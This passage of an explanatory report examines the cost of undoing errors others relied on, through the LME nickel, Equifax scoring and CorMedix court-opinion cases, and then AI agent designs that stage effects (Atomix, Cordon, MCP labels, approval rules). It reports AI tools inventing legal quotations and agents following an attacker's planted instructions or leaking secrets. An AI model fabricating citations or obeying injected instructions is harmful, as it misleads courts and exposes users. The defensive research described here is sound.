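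The exchange knew every trade it had to cancel, but it had no reliable record of when its staff had changed the price bands. Senior managers decided to cancel a morning's trading without knowing that their own staff had turned off the bands, the market's only automatic safeguard. They learned this only on about 9 March, and the exchange took more than two months to tell the regulator.

### Who bore the loss on nickel

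Elliott Associates, a hedge fund that had sold nickel that morning, told the High Court that the cancellation had cost it about $456 million (£360 million) in net profits. Jane Street, a trading firm, put its loss at around $15 million, according to The Independent's *US hedge fund loses £360m legal challenge against London Metal Exchange*. The court ruled against both on 29 November 2023, and the Court of Appeal dismissed Elliott's appeal on 7 October 2024.

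The law gave them few ways to recover the money. Brick Court Chambers' *Court of Appeal rejects $12 billion challenge to London Metal Exchange* (2024) explains that Parliament has made the exchange immune from damages claims over its regulatory work, except those under human rights law. Elliott argued that the exchange had interfered with its property. According to Linklaters' *Where public law and commercial contracts collide*, the judges agreed that the trades were property but held that Elliott's rights had always been subject to the exchange's power to cancel them.

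The undo cost would include what traders spent replacing the missing half of a matched pair of trades, the harm from eight days without a nickel market, and the legal bills. No court had to add these up, because the claims failed. Neither the $12 billion nor the $456 million measures this cost. The first is the value of the cancelled trades, and the second is mostly a transfer, because when a seller loses the profit on a cancelled trade, the buyer avoids a similar loss.

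In March 2025 the regulator fined the exchange £9,245,900, reduced from £13,208,400 because the exchange agreed to settle. The fine was for poor controls and training between January 2018 and the morning of the crisis, not for cancelling the trades. It was less than 3% of what Elliott alone said it had lost.

The London exchange cancelled trades made at prices it later judged unsound, which took profits away from the sellers. Nasdaq instead let the panicked sales of United shares stand, which left the loss with the sellers. Each exchange could choose which of its own trades to cancel, but it could not undo what traders had done elsewhere in the meantime.

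### Three weeks of wrong credit scores

Equifax sells American lenders credit scores, which estimate how likely someone is to repay a loan. It also sells "attributes", which are facts calculated from a person's credit history, such as whether they have ever been 60 days late on a credit card. On 17 March 2022, a software change made some of these calculations use a fixed date instead of the current one, according to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Consent Order* (2025) against the company. If the fixed date had been a year in the past, for example, a payment missed 18 months ago would have looked only six months old.

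Equifax started investigating on 22 March, partly fixed the error on 6 April and finished fixing it on 8 April, according to its settlement with Pennsylvania, the state Attorney General's *Assurance of Voluntary Compliance* (2024). By then, more than 600,000 people had received scores at least 10 points too low, including 139,000 whose scores were at least 25 points too low. Orrick's *Court grants preliminary approval of $100M FCRA class settlement* (2026) reports that a class action over the same error covers about four million people. That number is larger because it includes everyone for whom Equifax reported a score or an attribute that the error had changed by any amount.

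Lenders and insurers used the scores to decide whom to accept and what to charge. The error could also spread through the attributes, because other companies could use a wrong attribute in their own formulas and produce wrong scores that Equifax had never calculated.

Many of these scores probably made no difference. Suppose a lender charges 6% interest to anyone who scores 700 or more and 8% to everyone else. A borrower whose score falls from 725 to 715 pays nothing extra. One whose score falls from 705 to 695 pays about $19 more a month on a five-year loan of $20,000, or roughly $1,130 in total. The first borrower's score was high enough to stay above 700 despite the error, just as the bank account in Colombo and Pace's example still had money in it after a transfer failed.

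In August 2022, Equifax said its initial analysis indicated that only a small number of people might have received a different credit decision, according to Insurance Journal (2022). The CFPB later found that thousands might have been offered worse terms. Both statements could be accurate, since 6,000 people would be 1% of the 600,000. The cost to an individual could still be large. The first plaintiff, a woman in Florida, alleged that a wrong score had forced her into a car loan that cost about $150 more a month, which would come to $9,000 over five years.

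### Correcting the scores, and finding the loans

Correcting the scores themselves was fairly simple. Equifax calculates a score when a lender asks for one, so fixing the code corrected every new score. A company spokesperson said the error had not altered the information in people's credit reports.

Another Equifax error from the same month took much longer to correct because it did alter stored records. It duplicated some disputed debts in 46,400 people's files. Equifax fixed the code on 12 April 2022, but the CFPB found that the company did not finish removing the duplicates until at least November. Reversing an action can therefore be slow even within the system where it happened, if the mistake has been copied into many records.

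Correcting the scores did not help people who had already signed a loan. To find them, Equifax reran its calculations without the error and compared the results with what it had sent out, which produced a list of people and of reports to third parties. Warp reran page visits in a similar way after an attack. According to National Mortgage News' *Equifax settles complaint of coding error impacting scores*, Equifax had told lenders and insurers about the problem by the summer of 2022. It offered to reimburse them if they lowered a customer's interest rate or premium to what it should have been.

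That offer is close to the promise the building firm could make to anyone who relied on a posted date. Dozens of lenders and insurers repaid customers and claimed the money back, according to New York's attorney general. But a lender that went through its old decisions and refunded the extra interest would only break even, while one that ignored the notice would keep the interest. The building firm's promise would work better because the people who lost money would claim it themselves.

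By combining their records, Equifax and its customers could probably have identified most of the loans that lenders had approved at too high a price. Equifax knew which scores were wrong and who had received them, but it couldn't tell from a score what the lender had done with it. Each lender knew its own decisions and rules. If it had kept records of them, it could have rerun each decision with the corrected score and seen whether the result changed.

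Other decisions would have been much harder to find. Someone whose application failed might have borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate. The first lender would have no record of that loan, and the new lender might have used another company's score, leaving nothing to connect the loan to Equifax's error. Another applicant might have given up on buying a car. A few people had bought their own scores from Equifax and may have decided not to apply for anything.

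Equifax's list also had gaps. The company estimated that about 51,000 Pennsylvanians had received lower scores, but the Pennsylvania Attorney General noted that this left out an unknown number of "soft" inquiries. These are checks that don't appear on a person's credit report or affect their score. In New York, Equifax counted about 76,000 people, while the attorney general included soft inquiries and counted more than 77,000.

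### A settlement that does not depend on the loans

The *Class Settlement Agreement and Release*, which the parties filed in August 2026, avoids the search. Equifax will pay $100 million into a fund if the court gives final approval. It must also supply a list of everyone whose score or attribute differed in its rerun. Anyone on the list who files a valid claim will receive a proportional share of what is left after legal and administrative costs. Claimants get the same treatment whether they paid too much for a loan or never knew that a lender had checked their score.

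In the formula for undo cost, the list Equifax already had covers F (finding). The settlement skips nC (checking) and replaces mP (repairs) with a fixed sum. This is much cheaper than examining millions of credit decisions, but the payments will not match the harm. If all four million people claimed, the fund would provide $25 each before costs. That would cover five days of the extra payments alleged by the woman in Florida, and people who lost nothing would receive the same amount.

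The known payments serve different purposes:

| Payment by Equifax | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Federal order, January 2025 | $15 million | Penalty for the scoring error and for other failures, including poor handling of disputes |
| New York settlement | $725,000 | Settlement over the scoring error |
| Pennsylvania settlement, March 2024 | $485,000 | $470,000 in penalties and $15,000 in investigation costs |
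| Class settlement, awaiting final approval | $100 million | Payments to people on the list, legal fees and administration |

The federal figure comes from the CFPB's case summary, *Equifax Inc. and Equifax Information Services LLC*. Equifax did not admit wrongdoing in any of these agreements. Penalties don't correct anyone's loan, so only the class payments and the separate refunds through lenders approximate the cost of undoing the errors.

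Undoing the error has also taken far longer than fixing the code. The court gave the settlement preliminary approval on 17 August 2026, more than four years after the last wrong score. The final hearing is set for 22 January 2027, according to Gibbs Mura's *Landmark $100 Million Settlement Reached in Equifax Credit Score Misreporting Class Action*. A borrower who took out a five-year loan in April 2022 would still be making payments on that date.

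### A court opinion with invented quotations

On 30 June 2025, Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, refused a request by the drug company CorMedix to dismiss a lawsuit by its shareholders before trial. His opinion contained quotations that did not appear in the decisions it cited. Three times, he also gave the wrong outcome for an earlier case, writing that a judge had refused to dismiss it when the judge had dismissed it.

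It also attributed to the company's side two statements that the shareholders had never alleged, according to a letter to the judge from Grassley (2025), the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee. One was that CorMedix had "resolved all issues related to manufacturing". These errors could matter more than a faulty case citation, because the dispute was over what the company told its investors.

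Neals (2025) explained in a reply that a law student working as an intern had used ChatGPT for research, against the rules of the judge's office and the law school. Court staff had then published an early draft by mistake, before the usual checks. Had the draft gone through the normal review, someone might have corrected the AI system's errors with very little effort.

Shareholders of another company, Outlook Therapeutics, relied on the opinion within about three weeks. According to Above the Law's *Federal judge pulls opinion with fake quotes* (2025), they cited it in their own case as persuasive precedent, which judges may follow but don't have to. CorMedix's lawyers confirmed in a letter to Judge Neals on 22 July that the parties in the Outlook case were already arguing about the errors. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Federal Judge Withdraws Opinion* (2025) includes an excerpt from the letter.

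The reliance may therefore have helped to expose the mistake. When one side in a lawsuit cites an opinion, the other has a strong reason to look for faults in it. This supports the argument that people and systems downstream often correct errors themselves, as traders did with United's share price. But courts depend on opponents who are paid to check each other's claims, and the site manager had no such opponent when reading the delivery date.

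### Removing an opinion from the record

Judge Neals withdrew the opinion on 23 July, the day after the letter, and had it removed from the court's public list of documents in the case. On 19 August he issued a new one, which again refused to dismiss the lawsuit. The main decision in the CorMedix case held up without its faulty support, as did most of the medical meta-analyses that Xu and colleagues recalculated. The lawyers and the court still had to do the checking and rewriting.

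After the opinion was withdrawn, the brief that the Outlook shareholders had already filed still cited it. Someone on their side had to tell the court that the precedent no longer existed and argue the point again without it. Anyone who had downloaded the opinion also still had a copy, and a docket doesn't record how readers use what they download.

Neals wrote that the quick withdrawal had avoided any irreparable harm to the parties or their lawyers. That seems plausible for the CorMedix case, which reached the same result seven weeks later. The claim is weaker for the Outlook case, where people who had no part in the mistake had to spend time on it. The burden was probably modest, but it fell on the parties and the public.

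Senator Grassley asked Judge Neals to restore the original opinion to the docket so that the public could see what had happened. Neals said he had removed it because he didn't want anyone, especially people without lawyers, to cite it. Removal limits new reliance but makes existing reliance harder to check, because a lawyer who finds the June opinion cited in an old brief can't look it up on the docket to see which quotations were false. Keeping the opinion public with a clear warning on every page would serve both purposes better, as Cochrane's notes on affected medical reviews do, though some readers would no doubt ignore the warning.

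They also disagreed about whether the August opinion mentioned the withdrawn one. Grassley wrote that it didn't, but Neals quoted a footnote on its tenth page disclosing that the court had published a draft by accident and withdrawn it. The footnote, as quoted, doesn't mention false quotations, so a reader who had relied on one wouldn't learn from it what was wrong.

Reliance might be harder to avoid when the errors are in a court order, because officials have to obey an order while it is in force, whereas lawyers can decide whether to cite a precedent. On 20 July 2025, Judge Henry Wingate temporarily paused a Mississippi law against diversity programmes in public schools, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley scrutinizes federal judges' apparent AI use in drafting error-ridden rulings*. Bloomberg Law's *Judges called out for nonfactual rulings admit to use of AI* reports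 that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity to help draft the order, which referred to parties, allegations and quotations that had nothing to do with the case. Schools could have made plans under the order before anyone examined its reasoning.

*Above the Law* warned after the CorMedix withdrawal that legal mistakes can compound. A second judge could rely on a false quotation, and a third could then cite the second. But the documented chain in CorMedix was only one step long, from the opinion to the Outlook brief. The case is good evidence that people can rely on a false ruling within weeks, but it doesn't show that the reliance spreads further.

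### How an error becomes a case

The Equifax loans are one well-documented case, but one is enough to show that an institution can't always contain an error by correcting its own records. Such cases can't show how often corrections fail, however many there are, because they aren't a random sample. They became public because someone sued, a regulator investigated or a journalist noticed.

Errors that are cheap to correct rarely attract that attention. Suppose a company's agents make 10,000 mistakes a year, of which 9,900 cost $1 each to correct and 100 cost $1,611 each, like the wrong truss date. The average is $17.10. If half of the expensive mistakes lead to a public complaint and none of the cheap ones do, the average among the reported cases will be $1,611, or 94 times the true figure, even if every report is accurate.

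Equifax's routine work gives some idea of how many corrections go unreported. According to the CFPB, the company handles about 765,000 disputes a month from people questioning something in their credit files. Some are mistaken, and the bureau found that Equifax mishandled many of the valid ones. But even if only a small share led to a correction, there would be thousands of corrections for every case that reached a court.

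The bias can also work in the other direction, because an error that nobody discovers can't become a case either. Because Equifax was already removing the duplicated debts of March 2022, it found 10,000 more duplicates that its systems had created since January 2020. The oldest may have been in people's files for more than two years, and lenders may have acted on them.

Errors are also more likely to become public cases when good records exist. The exchange had a list of trades, Equifax had a list of scores, and the court had a public docket. These records helped identify the people affected, who could then sue or complain. If an agent's wrong answer spreads through conversations and private notes, the people who relied on it may never learn that others did too. Public cases may therefore overstate the cost of a typical known error and leave out some of the errors with the most unrecorded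 dependencies.

Mistakes of moderate size are probably also missing. The building firm's $1,611 would matter to the firm, but it is too little to justify a lawsuit and too ordinary for a newspaper to report. The site manager would call the crew, the supplier would bill the firm for storage, and the only public trace might be a delivery date changed from 8 June to 15 June.

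## Designs that limit reliance on an output before it is final

In most current agent software, an action takes effect as soon as the agent calls a tool. If the agent posts a delivery date, the site manager can read it immediately. The software deals with mistakes afterwards, usually by retrying or by compensation. The system in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, for example, logs every tool call. If a task fails, it works back through the log, undoing each action before the ones it depended on. This requires an opposite for each tool, such as "cancel flight" for "book flight". If the system can't find one, it treats the tool as having no side effects, which is safe for a tool that only searches for flights but wrong for one that sends e-mail.

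Some newer systems use staging instead, and hold certain effects back until the agent's work has passed a check.

### Holding effects back in Atomix

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) presents software that determines when each of an agent's effects may become permanent. The software groups the agent's tool calls into transactions. For each tool, a developer writes an adapter of about 17 lines of code that assigns the tool's effects to a class.

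Atomix buffers some effects, such as changes to local files, until the transaction commits. It also holds back irreversible effects, such as e-mails, and tells the agent that the message is queued so the agent can continue. Reversible effects, such as refundable hotel bookings, go ahead immediately, and Atomix cancels them if the transaction fails.

Before a transaction commits, Atomix makes sure that no earlier work can still change what the agent relied on. It numbers transactions in order and keeps a counter, called a frontier, for each resource, such as a customer's flight booking. The frontier reaches a number only when every lower-numbered transaction that uses the resource has finished. Transaction e can commit when

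frontier(r) ≥ e for every resource r that it read or changed.

Suppose transaction 5 is moving a customer's flight while transaction 7 reads the departure time and drafts an e-mail about it. The booking's frontier can't reach 7 until transaction 5 has finished, so Atomix doesn't send the e-mail before then. If transaction 5 changes the time, Atomix aborts transaction 7, which can start again with the new time. This gives e-mails the protection against dirty reads that databases give to stored values.

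To test the e-mail queue, Mohammadi and colleagues ran 500 trials in which a transaction failed and its e-mail should never have gone out.

| Method | Wrong e-mails sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Compensation after a failure | 400 |
| Restoring a checkpoint and retrying | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix, with e-mail in the wrong class | 300 |

Two other methods also sent none, but they needed more code for each tool. When the transaction succeeded, every method sent the e-mail. Atomix depends on the developer to label effects correctly, and the last row shows that it can't hold back an effect wrongly labelled as reversible.

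In another test, GPT-4.1 carried out 30 customer-service tasks while each tool call had a 30% chance of a fault. With Atomix, it completed 57% of the tasks without leaving duplicates or other residue. With six of the other methods, the figure was 0–7%, but restoring a checkpoint did about as well as Atomix, at 53%. Atomix's clearest advantage over restoring a checkpoint is therefore with irreversible effects.

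Holding effects back doesn't guarantee that they all take place together. If a transaction includes a payment and an e-mail, Atomix has to release one before the other. If the payment goes through and the e-mail then keeps failing, Atomix can only record what happened. To prevent this, both services would have to prepare their effects and then confirm them together, which most services don't support.

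Outsiders can also see reversible effects before the transaction commits. Atomix normally treats a database change as reversible, so the wrong truss date would have appeared on the schedule immediately. A developer could have made Atomix hold the date until the transaction committed, but it would still have released 8 June because nothing in the transaction had failed. Atomix relies on tests attached by the developer to check whether an output is true.

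### Checking a whole task in Cordon

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that applies an agent's changes to a shadow copy of the files that only the agent can see. The system holds outgoing messages in an outbox and records which earlier results the agent used to derive each new one. It checks the whole task against a set of rules before it releases anything.

For example, an agent investigating a website failure reads a log that contains a secret key, summarises the log, and then drafts a message to the technical team. Each step is routine, but together they could reveal the key. Cordon links the message to the summary and the summary to the log, so it can stop the message even if the key no longer appears in it word for word.

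Chen and colleagues built 45 workflows in which an unprotected agent did something harmful every time. Methods based on existing defences stopped the harm in 14 workflows, detected it too late in 5 and missed it in 26. Cordon stopped it in all 45. This is good evidence that Cordon works against the types of risk tested, which spread across several steps and are the kind it is designed to catch. On two standard sets of harmless tasks, agents did about as well with Cordon as without it.

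In 15 trials where an agent had made a bad change, Cordon typically took about 4 milliseconds to discard the change before release, and the agent could always continue afterwards. Once a message has left the outbox, Cordon can't take it back, but it can keep a record to help with compensation.

Cordon would probably have released the wrong date for the trusses too. The agent had permission to update the schedule and had derived the date from the carrier's message, so the update would not have broken any rule about secrets or access. With both systems, undoing a mistake before release can take almost no work, but only if someone or something detects it in time.

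### What tools declare about their effects

Trofimov and Novikov checked six agent systems, including Atomix, Cordon and RAC, against their list of eight anomalies. Atomix aims to prevent six of them at least in part, more than any other system. Anomaly A8 is caused by what outsiders do after seeing an effect, which none of the systems controls.

To limit reliance on an output before it is final, software would need to know in advance who can see a tool's effect and whether the tool can hold it back. Agents receive descriptions of many tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. Its four optional labels can mark a tool as read-only, destructive, safe to repeat or in contact with outside systems. These labels are only hints that the standard doesn't enforce.

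On 27 July 2026, Trofimov and Novikov copied the official MCP registry and requested tool lists from 9,234 servers. They received lists from 4,838, covering 98,291 tools. Of these, 74% had at least one label, but one publisher supplied 45% of the tools and gave all of them the full set of labels. Of the other publishers' tools, 47% had no label.

More labelling would help only a little, because the labels don't fully cover any of the eight guarantees that Trofimov and Novikov consider necessary. The "safe to repeat" label partly covers protection against duplicates. No label covers how to compensate for an effect, how to delay it or who can see it. A tool may still offer these features, but agent software has to get that information separately for each tool.

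The registry of 536 tools by Waghmare and Sufi (November 2026) is smaller and more detailed. Its draft ratings class just 31 tools as restorable, because restoration doesn't count as exact if an outsider has seen the change or acted on it. Another 18 allow compensation at a limited cost, and 39 have effects that are hard to recover from. The rest either change nothing or have irreversible effects.

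Waghmare and Sufi could compare their ratings with the standard labels for 481 tools. For 61 of these, the difference would change whether an agent had to ask a person for approval. The labels would let the agent use 20 tools without approval where the registry requires it, and would require approval for 41 that the registry allows without it. Since the ratings are drafts, the comparison shows disagreement but not which source is right.

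The registry also does not account for notifications that go out as a side effect of a tool's change, because it rates the tool by whether people can reverse the change itself. A schedule edit that alerts the panel supplier could therefore count as restorable, although the supplier has seen the date. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that the line between such notifications and deliberate disclosure needs clearer guidance.

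Little research exists on how well recovery works in agents that keep information between tasks. *Always-On Agents* covers 435 works on such agents, 27 of which have a rollback mechanism. None reported how often recovery succeeded after a record became corrupted, or what resources it required. The survey describes its counts as rough estimates, but it included extra searches for work on rollback and related subjects, so the small number is probably not just the result of missed works.

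### The price of staging

If someone finds a mistake while an output is still staged, no one has to find, check or repair decisions that depend on it. No one can have passed it on either, because no one has received it yet. But the building firm noticed the wrong date on Thursday, three days after the agent posted it. Holding every date for three days would also delay the correct ones and give the manager less time to find crews.

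In Atomix, an agent that stops responding can also delay every later transaction that uses the same resource until the software stops waiting for that agent.

A person can shorten the wait by approving actions individually, but that takes attention. In Cordon's tests on the 45 risky workflows, approving every request made tasks 23% longer on average. Excluding approval waits, tasks were about a quarter shorter than without Cordon, which suggests each approval took around 12 seconds. A manager who had to open the carrier's message and check the date would take longer. Rejecting every risky request made tasks 7.5% shorter, because the agent stopped early.

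Waghmare and Sufi estimated how often agents would have to ask for approval by applying several approval rules to recordings of agents at work. The recordings included 1,209 harmless runs and 29 in which they could identify the action that carried out an attacker's planted instructions.

| When the agent must ask | Requests in 1,209 harmless runs | Attack actions caught, out of 29 |
|---|---|---|
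| For high-severity actions only | 1,087 | 9 |
| For any action that changes something | 1,895 | 18 |
| According to its reversibility class and what it has read | 1,904 | 29 |

Waghmare and Sufi devised the last rule, which caught 11 more attacks than the second because it treats fetching a web page as a possible way to leak information. But it would have interrupted useful work by requiring approval in 651 of the 770 harmless runs in which the agent had succeeded.

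At one minute each and $60 an hour, 1,904 approvals would cost $1,904. The wrong truss date cost $1,611, so the approvals would pay for themselves if they prevented two such mistakes. If each approval took three minutes, they would have to prevent four. Both estimates hold only if the person approving an action notices when it is wrong, and someone who sees only a request to post the date 8 June has no reason to refuse it.

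### Provisional labels and expiry dates

The firm could post "8 June, provisional until noon on Wednesday" instead of holding the date back. At noon, someone would have to confirm the date with the carrier or remove it. Readers who respect the label would check the date again after that, so the firm wouldn't have to find them. The label also limits how many decisions might need repair, because nobody should base a new decision on the provisional date after it expires. But if the manager moved the crew on Tuesday and the date turned out to be wrong, the firm would still have to move the crew back.

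Trofimov and Novikov describe a stronger version, a hold that expires. If an agent holds a hotel room until six o'clock and doesn't confirm by then, the hotel makes the room available again, so the agent has nothing to undo. By contrast, when a label on a delivery date expires, any plans people made around that date remain in place.

Readers may not respect a label. Gong and colleagues found that describing another agent's answer as unverified made little difference to how likely models were to copy it. People warned about the continued influence effect still relied to some extent on a claim that had been corrected. The mail server that delayed its final bounce still sent a provisional notice that a hurried sender could act on.

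Labels also get lost when readers pass an output on. The manager might phone the crew and say that the trusses are coming on the 8th, without mentioning the Wednesday expiry. Software could copy the expiry date along with the delivery date, but only if it has somewhere to store both. According to *Always-On Agents*, most memory systems explicitly store only a memory's content, not details such as its source and who may use it. An agent with such a memory could save "trusses arrive 8 June" and treat it as settled a month later.

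Expiry dates have drawbacks even when the output is right. If eight readers each spend a minute rechecking the date, the firm spends $8 on every date it posts. Cautious readers may also wait for confirmation. If the supplier won't start work on the panels while the date is provisional, they could arrive late even though the date was right.

### Fewer permitted readers

Letting fewer people and agents see an output reduces the number of decisions that depend on it, which lowers the cost of finding, checking and repairing them. The savings depend on which readers the firm excludes. Eight decisions relied on the truss date, and five of them still held after the correction. Excluding the people behind those five would have saved $75 in checking and nothing in repairs. The manager, the purchasing agent and the supplier accounted for all $1,400 of repairs, but they most needed the date, so excluding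 them would have made the schedule nearly useless.

A mistake can also take longer to discover if fewer people see it. The false quotations in the CorMedix opinion were found within weeks partly because lawyers in another case had a reason to examine them.

Restricting access doesn't stop a permitted reader from telling others. In the earlier example where each decision leads to two more, eight original decisions grow to a total of 56 in three generations. If halving the number of readers cuts the original decisions to four, the total is 28 after three generations and 60 after four, so the restriction delays the growth by about one generation.

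Software can prevent some copying. For example, Cordon can block a message that an agent derived from restricted material, even if the message only summarises it, but it can't stop a manager from passing on the information by phone.

An organisation's ability to restrict readers also depends on who runs the other agents. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, distinguish between agents that one organisation governs, agents whose owners have agreed on shared rules, and agents in open environments with no central authority. The organisation's own controls cover less in each successive setting. The building firm can change what its purchasing agent sees. It would need a contract to limit what the panel supplier does with the date, and it probably has no say over the supplier's suppliers.

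### Recorded recipients and a duty to notify them

The firm could instead let everyone read the schedule, record who does, and tell those readers about any correction. Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) imposes a similar duty for personal data. Under Article 19, an organisation that corrects or erases someone's data must tell each recipient it disclosed the data to. The person whose data it is can also ask who the recipients are.

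A list of recipients mainly reduces the cost of finding dependent decisions, which was $90 for the truss date, but not the cost of checking them. Notifying recipients promptly can also reduce repairs. If the supplier had learned of the new date before starting the panels, the firm wouldn't have owed $500 for storage.

The GDPR duty to notify recipients doesn't apply if notification "proves impossible or involves disproportionate effort". Some limit is reasonable, since the burden of notifying everyone can outweigh the benefit. But the exception is most likely to apply when an output has spread furthest, which is also when the most decisions may depend on it. An organisation that kept no list could also argue that finding the recipients would take too much effort, so a duty to notify is much weaker without a duty to record recipients when the output is shared.

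Evidence of how well the GDPR duty works is limited. In 2025, 32 data protection authorities investigated how organisations handle erasure, and their questionnaire asked what steps organisations take to inform recipients. According to the European Data Protection Board's report on the results, *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), overall compliance among the 764 organisations that responded was "average". The summary lists seven recurring problems. None is specifically about notifying recipients, but one is that some organisations had trouble deleting data from their own backups.

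An organisation may not know everyone who has its output, because readers can pass it on. If the manager forwards the date to a subcontractor, the firm's list will include only the manager. The correction can still reach the subcontractor if every recipient keeps a list and forwards the notice, much as services running Aire sent one another repair messages. But if each step succeeds 90% of the time, a notice will get through three steps only 73% of the time.

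Agents create further copies when they summarise what they have read or use it to form new memories. *Always-On Agents* describes a method that withdraws everything an agent derived from a deleted record, then restores each item only after a check. It also cites a study in which information that a system had supposedly forgotten reappeared when researchers asked for it indirectly. Permanent logs make copies easier to trace but harder to delete. A list of who read what can itself be sensitive, so keeping one may create a new privacy risk.

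### Funds and insurance for losses

A fund or insurance policy would work like a promise by the firm to cover losses starting on a posted date. It would change who pays for repairs but not how much they cost, and it may make it cheaper to find decisions that relied on the agent's output.

Waghmare and Sufi's scheme includes a limited version, which can give an agent a budget for actions that someone can offset at a known cost, so the agent doesn't have to ask for approval each time. With a budget of $200, the purchasing agent could order the brackets without approval, because changing the order costs only $100. The budget is less suitable for posting a delivery date, because the agent can't know what other people will do with the date.

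A fund can still help when readers pass an output on. A subcontractor who heard the wrong date from the manager could claim for a wasted day even if they weren't on any list. They would need proof, such as a text message and an invoice, and someone would have to check the claim. Anyone who never learned that the date was wrong wouldn't know to claim.

If one date in 200 caused $1,400 in losses, the fund would need $7 for every date posted, plus the cost of handling claims. That $7 could be far too little if a few mistakes set off long chains of decisions, so the firm would probably have to cap its payments. Full cover could also make readers less careful, because a supplier who knows the firm will pay for storage has less reason to call the carrier before starting the panels. The firm could cover only part of each loss so that the supplier still gains from checking.

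### Offers that can't wait for a check

Staging works only if the software can get the information it needs before it releases anything. A negotiating agent has to make an offer before it gets the other side's answer, so Trofimov and Novikov argue that the best it can do may be to act first and compensate later.

Suppose the purchasing agent wants to know whether the panel supplier will accept $3,500. If the supplier publishes its prices, the agent can look them up without affecting anyone. If the supplier lets customers reserve production time for two days, the agent can make a reservation and let it expire. If the supplier does neither, the agent can find out only by making an offer. The supplier might then buy steel or turn another customer away, and withdrawing the offer wouldn't reverse either decision.

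The firm can still check the budget and the delivery date before the agent sends the offer, and hold back the payment and the crew's new rota until the supplier replies. It can also put an expiry date on the offer and state what it will pay if it withdraws early, so that the supplier can decide how much to spend before the deal is final. But even after a withdrawal, the supplier will know that the firm was willing to pay $3,500, and can use that in the next negotiation.
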